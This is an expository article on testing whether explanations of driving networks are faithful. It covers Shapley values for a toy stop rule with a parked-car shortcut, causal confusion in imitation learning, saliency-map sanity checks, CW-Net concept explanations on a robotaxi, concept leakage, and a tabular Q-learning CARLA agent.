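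| Change to the scene | Rule requires | Rule network | Shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light turns green, parked car stays | Go | Go | Stop |
| Parked car leaves, light stays red | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Light turns green and parked car leaves | Go | Go | Go |

Changing R while keeping B exposes the shortcut network, because it remains stopped at a green light. Tests that use only scenes like those in the training data can't expose it, because a green light on an empty crossing always comes with an empty roadside in those scenes, so R and B change together.

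### Shapley values from correlated data

Some attribution methods can credit the parked car even when they explain the rule network, which never uses it. The Shapley values in the previous section treated all 16 situations as equally likely. A method that estimates its averages from the eight training situations gives a different result. In that data, every situation with B=1 is a stop, so once B is fixed at 1, the average output is 1 whatever else is fixed.

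The four facts can be added in 24 orders. B comes first in six of them, raising the average from 5/8 to 1. It comes second in another six, two after each of the other facts, and adds 1/4 after R, 1/4 after E and 3/4 after P. When it comes third, it adds nothing after R and E, and 1/2 after either of the other pairs. It adds nothing when it comes last.

B = (6 × 3/8 + 2 × 5/4 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 24 = 27/96

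The same calculation gives 11/96 each for R and E, so the parked car's score is about two and a half times that of the red light. These are conditional Shapley values, which average over the training situations that match the fixed facts. Interventional Shapley values set the chosen facts and draw the others independently, which breaks the correlation.

| Fact | Conditional, either network | Interventional, rule network | Interventional, shortcut network |
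|---|---|---|---|
| R | 11/96 | 28/96 | 0 |
| E | 11/96 | 28/96 | 0 |
| P | −13/96 | −20/96 | 0 |
| B | 27/96 | 0 | 36/96 |

The conditional values are identical for the two networks because they depend only on outputs in situations where the networks agree. No amount of computation would change this, whereas the interventional values completely distinguish the two networks.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an even smaller example, a function that copies one of two correlated inputs. The interventional value of the unused input is zero, but its conditional value generally is not. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers consider credit for an unused input a merit, because that input carries information about the ones the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020)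 argues that both values are meaningful, and that the choice between them depends on whether the explanation should describe a particular model or the correlations in the data.

Specialists still disagree about which version to recommend. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour interventional values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because setting features independently of each other produces inputs that never occur in the data and can give strongly correlated features implausibly large scores. This objection is weaker in a toy simulator. The training data contains no green light beside a parked car, but that is an ordinary traffic scene and the designer can build it. The interventional version is the better choice for finding out what a driving network uses.

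### Causal confusion

Networks that learn by imitation have made this kind of mistake for years. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

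The team reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to what the network observed. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small digit in the corner of the screen. The network that was shown the digit predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than the network without it, but scored worse when it played.

De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that was given the car's past positions matched held-out recordings more closely than one that was not. But when the networks drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. This is strong evidence that we can learn little about why a network agrees with recorded driving from the agreement alone, although the driving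 experiment did not isolate which cue in the history caused the problem.

The proposed fix is to intervene on the network's inputs. The team trained a single network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different subsets and kept those that earned the most reward. In the two simplest tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit, which the team could confirm was correct because they had planted the digit. The method needs inputs that already correspond to separate facts, and it did worse when the team mixed the inputs together.

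In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that works without the expert or the reward. They vary the state in which each demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a true cause. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, which are much simpler tasks than driving.

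Causal confusion remains a problem in larger driving networks. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) cites it as the reason some networks do well on recordings but much worse in closed loop. The paper's own network, trained with a method designed to reduce it, had a mean success rate of 48.64 per cent on a demanding closed-loop benchmark, higher than the earlier systems it was compared with.

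Having a model write out its reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a written step about what would have prevented the accident. The models then chose whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed. With the extra step, one model's accuracy rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent where stopping was correct but fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent where keeping speed was correct, so part of the apparent improvement was more caution. Masking irrelevant objects in the videos changed the models' decisions about as often as masking the cause of the accident, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

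### Sanity checks for attribution methods

The parked-car example assumes that a faithful attribution method would respond to the difference between the two networks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the output of some popular methods barely depends on the network. A saliency map is an attribution displayed as a heat map over an image. The researchers produced maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and produced the maps again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

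Randomising the network's layers changed the maps of the plain gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel) and those of a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, stayed the same throughout. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

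In another check, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Such a network has learned nothing about what makes a picture a zero or a seven, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced maps that looked very similar to those of some methods. In a driving simulation, a comparable map would outline the traffic light because it has sharp edges, whichever network is driving.

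These checks can reject a method, but passing them proves little, because a map may change with the weights and still highlight the wrong object. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the weight check depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The method passed because the task let the experimenters know which object should matter, much as a traffic ruleset does.

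### Saliency maps and game agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with an experiment or other direct evidence. One claim was that an agent playing a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race.

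The team then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the state of the game in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. In Breakout, players and researchers had long believed that agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks, and the maps highlight the area around the tunnel. When the team moved the bricks, ball and paddle sideways, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel as it should have if the agent were looking for one.

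In Amidar, a maze game, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The team fixed the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, so the score did matter and the map had correctly highlighted it. But the highlighting hardly changed between conditions, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274). In the third test, the team moved enemies closer to and further from the player, and found no reliable effect on how strongly the map highlighted them.

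These tests covered two games and one kind of network, so they don't establish how often saliency maps mislead in general, but they do show how to turn a heat map into a testable claim. The team also distinguishes between kinds of intervention, which matters at a junction. Painting a grey square over the traffic light changes pixels without changing the state of the world, and the network may never have seen such an image. Switching the light in the simulator produces a proper image, but if the simulation keeps running, the crossing traffic also responds, so the tester has changed several things at once. The cleanest test is to switch the light in a frozen scene and record the network's next action.

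Later experiments have found similar gaps between scores and effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions from SHAP, a widely used estimator of Shapley values, with the effects of directly changing 116 features inside a network. With a linear classifier reading those features, the size of a SHAP score correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effect. The correlation for the direction of the effect was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. An engineer might learn from such scores roughly which features matter, but not whether a feature makes the car brake or accelerate.

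Training a network to have more plausible explanations may also leave its shortcuts in place. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants patches in images as shortcuts and compares training methods meant to discourage their use. Methods that made explanations more plausible did not necessarily reduce reliance on the patch, and vice versa. Methods that constrain the attributions did most to make explanations plausible, while a method that rewards the network for getting the answer from the relevant object alone did most to reduce reliance on the patch when patch and object were separable.

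### A planted cue in a steering network

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) came close to actually building the rule network and the shortcut network in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. Most of their work compares real road images with synthetic counterparts. But to check that their explanation method could detect a wrong reason at all, they trained two altered copies of a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image.

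Both copies were trained on images with a small patch in the top left, covering 4.9 per cent of the frame. In the cue-reliant copy's images, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering angle, and the road was unrelated to that angle. In the road-reliant copy's images, the road indicated the correct angle and the patch was uninformative.

The team checked that the training had worked before testing any explanation. The cue-reliant copy's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the angle encoded in the patch, and they hardly changed when the road was different but the patch was the same. The road-reliant copy's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the original network's.

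For the test, the team took 60 frames that they had not used in training and set the patch in each one to encode the original network's own prediction. This made the two copies equally good imitations of the original. The measure of agreement was

agreement = exp(−|difference in steering| / 0.2)

which is 1 for identical outputs. Both copies averaged 0.66, the value that a constant difference of about 0.08 would give. Anyone comparing only the outputs would have had no reason to prefer one copy to the other.

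The explanation method searches for a small change to the image that shifts the predicted steering by about 0.1, then maps how much each pixel changed. If the map's weight were unrelated to the patch, about 4.9 per cent of it would fall there by chance. The table gives the actual share as a multiple of this chance share.

| Network | Agreement with the original | Map weight on the patch, relative to chance |
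|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.9 |
| Road-reliant copy | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| Cue-reliant copy | 0.66 | 3.5 (95% interval 3.2 to 3.8) |

On all 60 frames, the cue-reliant copy's map put more than twice as much weight on the patch as the road-reliant copy's map did. The original network's map was also 2.1 times as far from the cue-reliant copy's map as from the road-reliant copy's. This is good evidence that the method can detect a difference in reasons when the outputs do not show one.

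This result is weaker evidence that the map describes those reasons accurately. A share of 3.5 times chance is about 17 per cent of the map's weight. The other five-sixths or so fell outside the patch, although the network barely responded to anything else. The patch was also easy to separate from the road because it sat in a corner with little road-related evidence. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tried patches that overlap the road. A stopped car directly below a traffic light would be a harder case.

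The team also applied the weight check of Adebayo and colleagues. As they randomised the steering network from the output inward, the rank correlation between the new map and the original fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44, then ended at 0.56 with every layer randomised. The map clearly depends on what the network has learned, but a good part of it remains without any learning, which the team attributes to the geometry of the input image.

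The planted-cue construction failed for two other networks, which mark the drivable area and the lane lines in an image. According to the team, a copy that gives the same output for the wrong reason is well defined only when the output is a single number. This seems plausible, since the brightness of one patch can encode an angle but not the outline of a road. The weight check could not replace the construction, because the randomised networks produced nearly constant maps, for which a rank correlation is undefined. Adding a cue to the images changed the maps more as the cue grew stronger, but almost any disturbance would have a similar effect.

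Two further results are reasons for caution. An earlier attempt to plant shortcuts in the synthetic images, using a gradient-based stand-in for the explanation method, produced no significant response, which the team blames on the stand-in. The team also repeated its comparison of real and synthetic images using plain gradient maps. For the steering network, the resulting distances had a rank correlation of only 0.128 with those from the method that passed the planted-cue test, compared with 0.874 for the drivable area.

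### Tests that need no known answer

Outside a simulator, testers may not know the rule or the shortcut, but they can still use removal tests, such as the comprehensiveness measure described earlier. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) use a removal test called ROAD on networks that classify traffic signs. ROAD removes pixels from most to least important according to the explanation, fills the gaps with noisy estimates to keep the image from looking too unnatural, and records the network's accuracy after each step. A steep drop in accuracy counts in the explanation's favour.

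The gaps must be filled because a network may otherwise fail on a damaged image just because it has never seen anything like it. An alternative test, ROAR, makes the damaged images familiar by retraining the network on them, but this creates a different network. If a tester deleted R, E and P from the eight training situations and retrained the rule network, the new one could learn from B and still get every answer right. The test would suggest that the light, the emergency status and the pedestrian did not matter, even though the original network had used only those three inputs.

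Suwal and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell faster as pixels were removed if the network had been pruned, meaning that some of its weights had been deleted. They concluded that pruning makes explanations more faithful. The faster drop could also mean that pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels, regardless of how good their explanation maps are. Removal tests are more convincing when they compare two explanations of the same network.

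Infidelity, another measure of this kind, changes the input in various ways and compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs. The score is the average squared difference, and lower is better. Suppose an attribution at the junction gives the red light a value of 1 and the parked car a value of 0. It predicts that the output will fall by 1 if the light turns green. This is right for the rule network but wrong for the shortcut network, where the attribution gets an error of 1. If every change in the test also removes the parked car, the prediction is right for both networks and the error is 0. For Shanklin and colleagues, any such measure leaves three decisions open: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. They argue that the tester has to justify each decision for the intended use.

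Prediction tests can cover explanations written in words. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads an explanation of an agent's action in the survival game Crafter and writes five predictions. Each prediction gives an edit to the situation and the action the agent should take after it. A program makes the edits and runs the agent. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

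The team used different rewards to train one agent to look for diamonds, one to collect items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Two agents sometimes took the same action in the same situation but followed different decision rules, so an explanation that made sense in the game could be true of one agent and false of the other. Explanations written by a language model with no access to the agent scored 0.14 for faithfulness and 0.99 for fluency. The best existing approach scored 0.20 for faithfulness.

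The team's own method splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the agent, and then rewrites the explanation to fit the results. It scored 0.46. The score was 0.18 when the language model only reflected on its draft and rewrote it, so the improvement came from testing the claims, not from better writing.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the score. The tests are generated from each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. The evaluating model can misread an explanation or propose an invalid edit, and no human took part in the evaluation. The model can also rely on general knowledge instead of the explanation. On a standard dataset about reoffending, a language model without access to the classifier scored 0.78, where guessing would give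 0.5. After the team retrained the classifier without its most important input, the score fell to 0.54. A language model that knows traffic law could likewise predict most stops at red lights without learning anything about the network.

For the shortcut network, the explanation "it follows the stop rule" correctly predicts the network's action in all eight training situations and in none of the other eight. Its score on a prediction test could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which situations the tester chooses.

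### Choosing the interventions with the rule

Researchers who grade explanations against the rule can accept all of this and still defend their approach. Every test above depends on choosing well what to change, and the rule helps because it specifies which facts should matter and when each one determines the action. In a simulator, the designer can let a shortcut match the rule during training and then separate the two. This is much harder with nuPlan's recordings, where the traffic lights are inferred.

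With the stop rule, the designer can run the network in all 16 situations. If it takes the correct action in every one, it computes the same function as the rule, so the rule's sufficient reasons and single changes also hold for the network's behaviour, though not necessarily for its internal steps. If it fails in any, the designer can test whether explanations are faithful against the network's own 16 outputs and use the original rule to judge only the driving. For the shortcut network at the red light, the only minimal sufficient reason is {B=1}, the only single change that lets the car go is removing the parked car, and the interventional Shapley value of B is 3/8.

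The designer can also deliberately train both networks and apply the same explanation method to each in a situation where they act alike. A faithful method must give different explanations, as the method of Safaei and colleagues did for their two copies. This test is stricter than randomising the weights, because both networks are competent and the designer knows how they differ.

Running every situation is practical for the stop rule, and probably for GridDrive's Hard ruleset, although a full test there would also need to vary the agent's coordinates and its map of visited cells. In such a world, the observation at least lists every cue the network could be using at that moment. A camera image provides no such list, so even if the designer of a CARLA test separates the red light from the stopped car, the network may be responding to a shadow or a building at that junction which nobody thought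 to vary.

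## The view that explanations must be tried on real cars

Most research on explaining driving networks has stayed in simulations or toy problems, so it is unclear whether the explanations would help anyone in a real self-driving car. Eoin Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, make this complaint in a September 2026 *Nature* paper. They installed an explanation method called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in a Motional robotaxi and showed its output to a safety driver, whose job is to take over when the car makes a mistake.

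A safety driver needs to predict when the car will fail. An explanation method could match a ruleset perfectly and pass every test in the previous section without improving those predictions. A network trained on real driving can also learn errors that no designer of a toy simulator thought to plant.

### Replacing the planner's last layer

The planner is the part of the car's software that decides where to drive. Motional's planner compares candidate trajectories, which are possible paths for the next few seconds. A neural network computes an internal description of each candidate in the current scene. A final layer, the reward layer, turns each description into a score, and the planner picks the highest-scoring candidate.

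CW-Net replaces only that last step. The team removed the reward layer and put two parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, which turns the internal description into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, which receives only those probabilities. The team froze the weights in the rest of the network.

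original planner: score = reward(description)

with CW-Net: score = new reward(concepts(description))

Training adjusts the new parts to minimise two losses (measures of error). One penalises concept probabilities that disagree with the labels in the training data. The other penalises driving decisions that differ from those of the planner CW-Net is meant to mimic. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

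An invented example with three concepts shows how the concepts control the car. Suppose the new reward layer computes

score = 2 × normal speed − 3 × stopped vehicle − 4 × cyclist

and the planner is comparing two candidates.

| Candidate | Normal speed | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

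The planner stops. If an engineer lowers the stopped-vehicle probability for driving on from 0.8 to 0.1, that option's score rises to 1.1 and the planner selects it. Lowering the cyclist probability to zero instead raises the score only to −0.6, and the planner still stops. The stop therefore depended on the stopped vehicle, not on the cyclist. Researchers call changing a concept's probability in this way a concept intervention.

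The new reward layer has no other source of information, so the concepts can't be an explanation that a separate program made up after the decision. This is what the team means by "causally faithful" explanations. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which are understandable but may be inaccurate. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, also reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading driving algorithms.

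### Three stops on the road

The team let the car drive itself while a display showed CW-Net's concepts. The planner was an earlier experimental version, which Tomov described as competitive but with notable gaps that CW-Net might help explain. That was a sensible choice for a first trial, but an explanation method has more to reveal about a planner with known gaps than about a better one.

In one case the car stopped near parked cars. The stop alone doesn't show whether the planner treated them as traffic waiting ahead, kept away from them as obstacles, or was responding to something else nearby. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" can narrow down the reason, because its probability feeds into the scores.

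In another case the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov describes this as the planner "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data, and says the explanation helped the researchers predict the behaviour and eventually fix it.

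The car still stopped without the cone, which is good evidence against the driver's theory. It is weaker evidence that the phantom vehicle caused the stop, because the experiment did not remove that vehicle. The architecture adds some support, since the stopped-vehicle probability is used to compute the scores. The researchers could confirm that this probability was decisive by taking the recorded internal descriptions from that stop, lowering it alone, as in the example above, and checking whether the planner then ranks driving on above stopping.

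In the third case, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver concluded that it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

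These three incidents on a test track don't show how often CW-Net would correct a driver or mislead one. But they do show, as a score against a ruleset can't, that an experienced driver watching a real car formed a wrong and potentially dangerous belief about it, and that the display gave the driver a reason to drop that belief.

### The online studies

The team also ran larger online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes their designs. One study had nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. A separate study of situational awareness compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. It analysed data from 99 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks.

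Participants who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News calls the improvement significant, which in statistics means that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A significant improvement can still be small, and a company would need to know its size before putting another display in front of a driver.

The comparison group saw speed and steering instead of an empty screen, so the benefit probably came from the concepts and not just from having a display. But a person was driving when the team made the recordings on public roads. The planner's choices didn't move the car, whereas in closed loop they would, and nobody had to decide whether to take over. The studies therefore test whether explanations help people anticipate a planner, but not whether they prevent accidents.

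The Rundown also reports limitations that the team lists on its project page. CW-Net is a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production version would have to avoid distracting them.

### Explaining the planner and explaining the vehicle

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The cyclist case in the same article is a counterexample, because the car braked but no concept on the display was the reason. At least three parts of the car contributed to what the safety driver saw.

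| Part of the car | What it did near the cyclist | Covered by CW-Net? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system | Detected the cyclist | No |
| Experimental planner | Received no cyclist data and chose unsafe trajectories | Yes |
| Backup braking system | Overrode the planner and stopped the car | No |

CW-Net can faithfully explain why the planner chose this trajectory, but a passenger who takes that as the reason the car stopped will be misled. The stop came from emergency braking, which happens outside the planner, so the concept display could not have shown the real cause.

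Accounts of the case differ on how much the display revealed. According to MIT News, the explanations showed that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown reports more carefully that the low cyclist value raised doubts and that the researchers established the full cause afterwards. The second account fits the architecture better, because only an investigation of the whole car could show why the value was low. The planner might never have received the cyclist's position, might have received it and not used it, or might have been avoiding a cyclist that the concept classifier failed to recognise.

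The team can reply that it claimed causal faithfulness only for the planner, and that in this case the planner was the part people needed to know about. A driver who learns "the planner isn't taking account of this cyclist" can slow down earlier without knowing about emergency brakes. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim narrower than Tomov's sentence about braking. A partial remedy seems simple. The car's software could record which component controlled the brakes and show that next to the concepts, so that "emergency braking" appears when something other than the planner is stopping the car.

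Another gap is between CW-Net and the planner it was built from, because CW-Net keeps most of the original network but makes the final choice in a new way. In the main design, CW-Net drives the car and its concepts feed into the final scoring, so they explain the driving. If a company instead ran the original planner and used CW-Net only as a commentary, the explanation would be an imitation fitted afterwards. Similar driving scores wouldn't settle whether the two reach their decisions in the same way. In work by Safaei and colleagues, two steering networks matched a third equally well for different reasons.

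### A concept that controls the car and is wrong about the road

The phantom vehicle shows that a concept can determine a decision even when it is false of the scene. Reporting that concept helps an engineer. If the planner brakes because it represents a stopped vehicle that isn't there, "approaching stopped vehicle" faithfully reports the mistake, and a method that returned the true state of the road would hide it. But a passenger may read the same words as a statement about the road. The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results include errors in concept classification, so a driver can't use the display as an independent check on what is ahead.

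The case is harder when a concept's name misdescribes the network as well as the road. The shortcut network from the previous section, which stops whenever a car is parked at the roadside (B=1), can serve as an example. Suppose a designer freezes that network, which has kept no information except B, and adds a classifier for three concepts, "red light", "emergency vehicle" and "pedestrian on the crossing", with a new final layer that takes only those three as input.

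The best the classifier can then do is learn how often each concept occurs with and without a parked car in the eight training situations.

| Concept | Probability when B=1 | Probability when B=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 4/5 | 0 |

The new final layer can reproduce the old driving exactly with the rule "stop if the pedestrian probability is above one half". At an empty crossing with a red light and a parked car, the display reads "pedestrian, 80 per cent" and the car stops. If the designer sets that probability to zero, the car drives on. The pedestrian concept therefore controls the decision by the test of concept interventions, even though it actually detects parked cars.

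Checking the concept's accuracy on ordinary data would not reveal this. If any probability above one half counts as "yes", the pedestrian concept is right in seven of the eight training situations, but in only one of the eight that the designer left out.

An error this extreme is unlikely in CW-Net, because a real planner's internal description holds far more than one fact, and 130 million labelled scenes allow a classifier to separate cues that go together in a small dataset. But the example shows why engineers need two tests for any concept on the display. They can change its value to find out whether it influences the decision, but they can only find out whether its name is accurate by changing the scene.

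### What else a concept probability can carry

A concept can also be accurate and still carry information its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict a label from those concepts. CW-Net's last two parts have the same structure. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a concept value encoding more than the probability that the concept is present.

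*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is. One network learned the concepts separately from the label and passed on only zeros and ones. Its values for the first concept were close to the true ones, except where the network was uncertain. Other networks learned the concepts and label together and passed on probabilities. Their values for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. When training put very little weight on getting the concepts right, the distribution of these values looked more like the label's than the first concept's.

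The same thing can happen at a junction. Suppose the car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing, and that each is true half the time, independently. A network reports these values for "red light":

- 0.9 when the light is red
- 0.4 when the light is green and a pedestrian is crossing
- 0.1 when the light is green and the crossing is clear

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept is always right. But a final layer that stops the car whenever the red-light value is above 0.25 also gets every decision right, using that value alone. The amount of leakage can be calculated from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The true colour of the light carries 0.31 bits about whether the car must stop, and the reported value carries 0.81. Parisini and colleagues call the extra half bit concepts-task leakage. There is also interconcept leakage,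 because the reported value carries half a bit about the pedestrian and the true colour carries none.

An engineer who sees "red light, 40 per cent" would think the network is unsure about the light. If the light is clearly green and the engineer corrects the value to zero, the car drives toward the pedestrian.

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage: concept values that can hold too much detail, a list of concepts that leaves out something the task needs, a final layer of the wrong form, and too little weight on learning the concepts correctly. They didn't test CW-Net, but at least the first two are plausible causes of leakage in it. Its new reward layer receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. A short list of named concepts probably also leaves out something that matters in choosing a trajectory, and one of the two losses rewards the new parts for recovering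 whatever is missing.

The close match in driving performance could even be a warning sign. If a list of concepts is incomplete and the car drives as well as before, the probabilities may still contain the missing information. Alternatively, the candidates may already be so sensible that choosing among them takes little information.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that uses the concepts least related to the task. The tester trains one simple classifier to predict the label from the true values of those concepts and another to predict it from the network's values. If the second does much better, the network's values contain extra information about the label. With CW-Net, a tester could try to predict braking from concepts that should be unrelated to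 it.

Low leakage alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four types of concept model, trained on concepts that a program had discovered.

| Model, from most to least leakage | Interconcept leakage | Concepts-task leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.041 | 0.108 |
| CEM | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| CBM | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| ECBM | 0.000 | 0.002 |

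ECBM has by far the lowest leakage scores, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the prediction. CW-Net's main design rules out that failure because it has to compute its output scores from the concepts, but this requirement also encourages leakage.

An obvious remedy is to round each concept to zero or one before passing it on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this design a hard concept bottleneck model. Parisini and colleagues treat such a model as free of leakage by definition if its concepts are also learned separately from the task. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that leakage still occurs with values of zero and one, though less of it. Rounding would also discard information that CW-Net may need, because "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.55 and at 0.99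 may require different driving.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that may use nothing else loses accuracy. In an experiment on identifying bird species, missing concepts reduced performance more in the models that limited leakage most. If the list lacks something the task needs, even a leak-free model doesn't fully explain its task. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls some leakage benign and proposes testing a model by giving it the correct concept values and checking whether its decisions improve as they should. Training can encourage this by making the model perform well when all its concepts have been corrected.

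That is a good reply for an engineer who wants to know whether correcting a concept helps, but it is less reassuring for a driver who assumes the display shows everything the planner used. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers it a legitimate concern that leakage can encourage shortcuts and make interventions unreliable when conditions change. Cars face changing conditions all the time. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that CW-Net's named concepts influence the planner's choice, but that how much of this influence matches their names has not yet been measured.

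### Using the road and the simulator together

The road tests resemble the simulator experiments of the previous section more than the argument for real cars might suggest. Removing the cone was the same kind of intervention on the scene as removing the parked car at the junction. CW-Net also grew out of earlier work in simulated domains. The team's results therefore support going on to road tests after simulation, but they give no reason to skip simulation.

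A simulator would be the better place to study the cyclist case in detail. A tester could switch the cyclist input on and off, disable the emergency brakes and watch what the planner does, which would be too dangerous with a real cyclist. The tester could also place a stopped vehicle at many distances and compare CW-Net's probability with the known state, or move a pedestrian while the light stays green to see whether the red-light value changes.

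Tomov traces the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data. The stop may have depended on some detail of the test site that no designer would have thought to simulate.

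## Whether checks that work on small agents work on large driving networks

A designer can run a network in all 16 situations of the stop rule, but not in every situation a robotaxi might meet on the road. Researchers have tested explanations on agents ranging from a table of numbers to models with ten billion weights, and some of their checks work only because the agent is small.

### A driving agent without a network

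In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a CARLA agent that is just a table of values, one for each combination of state and action. A state consists of seven facts, each divided into a few ranges or types: speed, steering, position in the lane, direction relative to the route, the type of any nearby object, the gap to it, and whether it is in the car's path. Every 0.2 seconds the agent takes the action with the highest value for its current state. The nine possible actions combine steering left, straight or right with throttle, coasting or braking. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, who crosses in 80 per cent of the training episodes.

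The agent learns by Q-learning. After each step it updates the value Q of the action a that it took in state s:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and γ, which is 0.98, makes later rewards count slightly less. If the step ends the episode, the update leaves out the term for the next state. The step size α is n to the power −0.6, where n is the number of updates to that entry so far, so α is 1 for the first update and 0.063 for the hundredth. If driving straight in some state has a value of 40 and, on the hundredth try, the car leaves the road and loses 100 points, the bracket is about −100 − 40 = −140, and the value falls by about 9, to 31.

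The agent earns a point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 per decision and 0.4 for standing still unnecessarily. Collisions and road departures carry penalties and end the episode. Four lesser events cost one point each:

- failure to yield, which means driving at 1.5 metres per second or faster within 4 metres of a pedestrian who is on the car's path or entering it
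- an offside excursion, with a corner of the car in the oncoming lane
- lane-edge contact, with a corner off the road but the centre still on it
- insufficient clearance, with an object less than 2 metres ahead or 1 metre to the side

Irfan and colleagues call every training step with one of these events a bad experience, and ask whether such experiences explain the agent's decisions.

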